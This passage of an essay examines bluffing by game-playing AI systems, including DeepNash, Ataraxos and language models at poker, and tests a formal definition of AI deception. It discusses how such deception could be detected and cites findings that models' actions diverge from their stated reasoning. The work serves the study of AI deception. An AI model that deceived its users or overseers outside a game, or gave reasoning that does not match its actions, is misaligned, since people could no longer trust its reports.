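Much of DeepNash's play is randomizing or withholding. It can produce billions of different starting arrangements, and occasionally leaves its Flag without the usual Bombs around it, so that opponents can't be sure where to look. In one game it could have captured a 6 with its 9, which would have revealed the 9, but it gave that move zero probability. Perolat and colleagues think keeping the 9 hidden was probably worth more than capturing the 6.

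They also describe three bluffs. The table separates the moves from what they infer about the opponent.

| | What happened | What they infer |
|---|---|---|
| Weak piece as strong | An unrevealed Scout chased an 8. The opponent led it to the Spy, attacked it and lost the Spy. | The opponent thought the Scout was probably the 10. |
| Strong piece as weak | An unrevealed 10 advanced. The opponent attacked it with an 8 and lost the 8. | The opponent thought it was a weaker piece, perhaps the Spy. |
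| Scout as Spy | An unrevealed Scout approached the opponent's 10. DeepNash's 7 later captured a 5 that might have taken the Scout. | The Scout could easily pass for a Spy. |

The inference is strongest in the first case, because attacking with a Spy makes little sense unless the target may be the 10. But the opponent may have thought the target was unlikely to be the 10 and still worth risking a Spy. In the second case, an 8 beats most movable pieces, so the attack could have been a reasonable gamble even if the opponent didn't suspect a Spy. The third inference is the weakest, since nothing the opponent did clearly shows what they took the Scout to be. Perolat and colleagues acknowledge that words such as "deception" describe the play "in a way a human observer might naturally interpret it".

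We would need to know how often DeepNash chases with each piece to work out what the first opponent should have believed. Suppose it has ten unrevealed pieces, including the 10 and three Scouts. If it always chases an 8 with the 10, chases with each Scout one time in nine, and never chases with the others, a chase raises the probability that the piece is the 10 from 10 to 75 per cent and lowers the probability that it is a Scout from 30 to 25 per cent. When the piece is a Scout and the chase wins a Spy, the chase meets the accuracy test, much like a poker bluff.

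To find out whether DeepNash's bluff meets the systematic-error test, researchers would need to compare how often such a chase is a bluff with how often the human players expected it to be one. They could count the bluffs in games DeepNash plays against itself, but they would have to ask the players what they expected.

### The strongest programs now

DeepNash is no longer the best Stratego program. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, introduced Ataraxos, which beat Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, by 15 wins to 1 with 4 draws. Niemeijer had three weeks to look for weaknesses and knew the program would not adapt. Ataraxos then won 38 of 40 games against players at the 2025 world championship. It cost a few thousand dollars to train, and its self-play training used about 1/500 as much computation as DeepNash's.

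Unlike DeepNash, Ataraxos estimates what the opponent's hidden pieces are. Before each move, it samples many possible arrangements from a second network, plays each candidate move forward against a simulated opponent, and raises the probability of the moves that turn out best. The simulated opponent doesn't see Ataraxos's pieces either, so a bluff can turn out well if it leads to a bad reply. Ataraxos also beat three of the four top-ranked players at Barrage, a version with eight pieces a side that Sokota and colleagues say demands more bluffing. They didn't count bluffs in their evaluation, so it doesn't show how much bluffing contributed to the wins.

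In no-limit hold'em, where players choose their own bet sizes, the strongest program in published tests is GTO Wizard AI. It also approximates an equilibrium, and it doesn't adapt to particular opponents. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2022 it beat Slumbot, the last winner of the annual computer poker competition, by 19.4 big blinds per 100 hands. Strong professionals win about 5 per 100.

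### Language models at the card table

Language models learn mainly from text, including a great deal about bluffing. Provost and colleagues had several of them play 5,000 hands of poker each against GTO Wizard AI. The best, GPT-5.3, lost 16 big blinds per 100 hands. GPT-4 lost 136, more than the 65 or so that a player would have lost by folding whenever possible.

The models mixed their actions too little. When GPT-5.3 faced an opening raise, it reraised only with its very best hands and called with almost everything else, so its reraise was an honest signal of strength. An opponent who noticed this could safely fold, as Sam could if Nora bet only kings.

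Li, Wang and Huang (2026), in *PokerSkill*, gave language models rules that experienced players had written for particular situations, including when to bluff. GPT-5.5 lost 5.7 big blinds per 100 hands with these rules, compared with 13.2 without them. Language models were still losing to the best specialized program in May 2026, but they had improved so quickly that these figures may soon be out of date.

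*Beyond Reasoning* (2025) tested older models at Liar's Poker, a game of bidding on hidden digits. GPT-4.1 and o3 bid without randomizing and generally played as if nobody was bluffing. GPT-4.1 lost to a program trained by self-play 60 per cent of the time, and o3 lost to it 55 per cent of the time.

Singla, Garg and Singh (2026), in *Poker Arena*, seated seven models at one table for 1,000 hands. They counted a bet or raise as a bluff if the player had less than a 35 per cent chance of winning, and had another model judge whether the player's written reasoning showed awareness that the hand was weak. Grok 4 got the highest score for bluffing but made only six bluffs after the opening round of betting. The judge found all six deliberate, and four made everyone else fold. Six bluffs are too few to show whether a player bluffs at the right rate.

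Lin and Hou (2026), in *Readable Minds*, counted many more bluffs. They had three copies of Claude play 20 sessions of 100 hands each, and varied whether the players could keep notes and whether they got strategic advice. Simple bluffs appeared in 14 to 25 per cent of hands in every condition. Bluffs based on a prediction that a particular opponent would fold appeared in 18.2 per cent of hands when players had notes and advice, 11.6 per cent when they had only notes, and never without notes. One player noted that its opponent Doyle folded to aggression, then raised three times with a weak hand until Doyle folded.

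The zero may exaggerate the effect of memory, because players without notes had nowhere to record predictions and Lin and Hou had forbidden them to write any. The notes were also not very accurate, since only 55 per cent of the labels players gave their opponents pointed in the right direction.

### Intention without a mind

Language models at least write down reasons for their bets. DeepNash outputs only probabilities for its moves, so we can't look for its intentions in what it writes. In 2023 Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues proposed a definition that avoids the problem by reading belief and intention off behaviour. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, state it in three conditions. An agent S deceives another agent T about a proposition if

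1. S intentionally causes T's decision,
2. T believes the proposition and it is false, and
3. S does not believe it.

An agent believes a statement if it acts as though it had observed that the statement was true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that the statement was false. It intends an outcome if it chose its strategy over another to bring about that outcome. To test for intention, we suppose that the outcome would happen anyway and ask whether the agent would be just as willing to use the other strategy. We can work out the answer from a causal model of the game, which maps how each hidden fact and decision affects the others.

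Their example is an army that is strong nine times in ten and can defend or retreat. An enemy sees which it does and attacks only if it thinks the army is weak. The army gets 2 points for avoiding an attack and 1 more for defending when strong or retreating when weak. In one equilibrium, the army always defends, and the enemy would attack only if the army retreated.

When a weak army defends, the enemy holds back, as it would if it had seen that the army was strong. It would have attacked if it had seen that the army was weak, so by this definition it believes that the army is strong. The weak army defends to prevent the attack, because if the enemy were certain to hold back anyway, the army would prefer to retreat and get 3 points instead of 2. The army would defend whether it was strong or weak, so by this definition it has no belief about its own strength. It therefore doesn't believe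 that it is strong, and it meets all three conditions.

But the enemy thought the army was strong with probability 0.9 before it saw anything, and it still does afterwards, because weak and strong armies both defend. By the accuracy test the weak army doesn't deceive, and it looks more like the car seller who keeps quiet. The formal conditions in Ward's definition require only that S cause T's *decision*, so T may already hold the false belief, though the definition is often summed up as intentionally causing one.

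The definition gives a better answer for the penalty kick. A goalkeeper who dives left counts as believing the ball is going left, because he acts as he would if he knew it was, even if he thinks that side is less likely. But the kicker can't influence a dive that happens at the same moment as the kick. As *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) explains, an agent can't intentionally cause what it can't influence, so the kicker doesn't deceive.

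### Testing the Scout's chase

In DeepNash's first bluff, the proposition "the chasing piece is the 10" was false. To apply the definition, we would have to find out whether the opponent and DeepNash each believed this proposition, and why DeepNash chased.

To test the opponent's belief, we would replay the position with the piece's identity revealed. The second condition holds if the opponent still attacks with the Spy when the piece is the 10, but not when it is a Scout. A human player would remember the first game, but researchers could run this test with a program as the opponent.

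DeepNash's own belief is easier to check, because its input includes the identity of its own pieces. Researchers could swap the Scout for the 10 and see whether DeepNash plays differently. For example, it should keep a real 10 away from a square where a Spy may be, while risking a Scout there matters much less. The third condition would hold even if DeepNash played both pieces the same way, as it does for the weak army.

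Intention is the hardest to test. Changing the opponent during a game would tell us little, because DeepNash's network is fixed and would choose its move in the same way. Under the definition, intention depends on which strategy the agent would have adopted if its actions had different effects, so we would have to retrain it. Sahbane and colleagues did this in their war game by preventing the army's action from affecting the enemy's decision during training. The weak army then learned to retreat, which confirms that it had been defending to influence the enemy's response.

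The same method would be too indiscriminate for Stratego, because almost every good move depends on how the opponent will respond. Sahbane and colleagues found a similar problem in a second game. Their agent could score only by influencing the other player, so it learned nothing when they removed that influence.

A more precise test would let opponents respond to where the pieces are, but prevent a chase from changing what they think the chasing piece is. If DeepNash were trained against such opponents and its Scouts stopped chasing 8s, the original chase must have worked by changing opponents' beliefs. If the Scouts still chased 8s, the chase may have had another purpose, such as driving the 8 away from a useful square. The test would take less computation with Ataraxos, because researchers could change the simulated opponent it uses to choose a move without retraining the whole program.

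This test is also stricter than Ward's first condition. A player who chases an 8 with a real 10 is trying to influence the opponent's decision too, but doesn't need the opponent to believe anything false.

### Problems with reading beliefs off moves

Poker exposes a weakness in the definition of belief. When Nora bets and Sam has a queen, he gives the king a probability of 3/4, then folds two times in three and calls otherwise. He counts as believing that she has the king if he folds, because he acts as though he had seen it, and as believing that she has the jack if he calls. Yet his probabilities are the same in both cases, and only his random choice differs. The definition seems to describe Sam's action better than his belief, though one might welcome the result because a bluff works only when he folds.

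The definition of intention also has trouble with mixed strategies. In equilibrium, Nora is already willing to check a jack, so we can't learn why she bet by guaranteeing the bluff's result. As with the accuracy test, we can fix this by looking only at the hands in which Sam has a queen, where the bluff is profitable.

Later writers have raised broader doubts about attributing mental states to AI systems, especially language models. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) argues that a deceiver must privately keep an accurate picture of the truth while misleading someone else, and urges caution where experiments can't establish both. Ward's third condition is weaker, because it requires only that the agent not believe the falsehood, and an agent with no view meets it too. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) accepts that a system has a belief to the extent that assuming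 so helps us predict its behaviour, but finds this standard hard to apply to language models. It suggests that testing only behaviour, without attributing beliefs, may be more fruitful.

Asking a model what it believes isn't a reliable way to find out. Joshi (2026), in *Confident at the moment of action*, had language models play a kind of chess in which the piece that must be captured to win is secret and can change during the game. On every turn, the model stated how likely each enemy piece was to be the secret one. In 62 cases, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite captured a piece that it had given at least a 50% chance of being the secret one, and it was right in only one of them. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (2026) finds that models' actions in poker diverge from their stated reasoning. This divergence is also a problem for Singla and colleagues' method of judging bluffs by what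 the player wrote. Even if the writing accurately shows that the model knew its hand was weak, that bears only on Ward's third condition and doesn't show why the model bet.

Some researchers define deception without requiring intention. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey, counts as deception any behaviour that leads a receiver to form a false belief and act in a way that benefits the system. This definition would probably cover the Scout's chase. *Four Bridges* (2026), a study of language models in a game with secret information, adds that deceptive actions are still deceptive when they are rational within the game.

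*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) objects that such broad definitions can identify a risk without explaining the behaviour. For instance, a system may produce a falsehood because it has learned a common misconception, not because the falsehood misleads anyone. Retraining DeepNash against opponents whose beliefs a chase can't change would address this objection by showing whether the bluff survives in the program's strategy *because* it misleads. Fallis and Lewis ask a similar question about the firefly's flash. Neither question requires deciding whether the firefly or the program has a mind.
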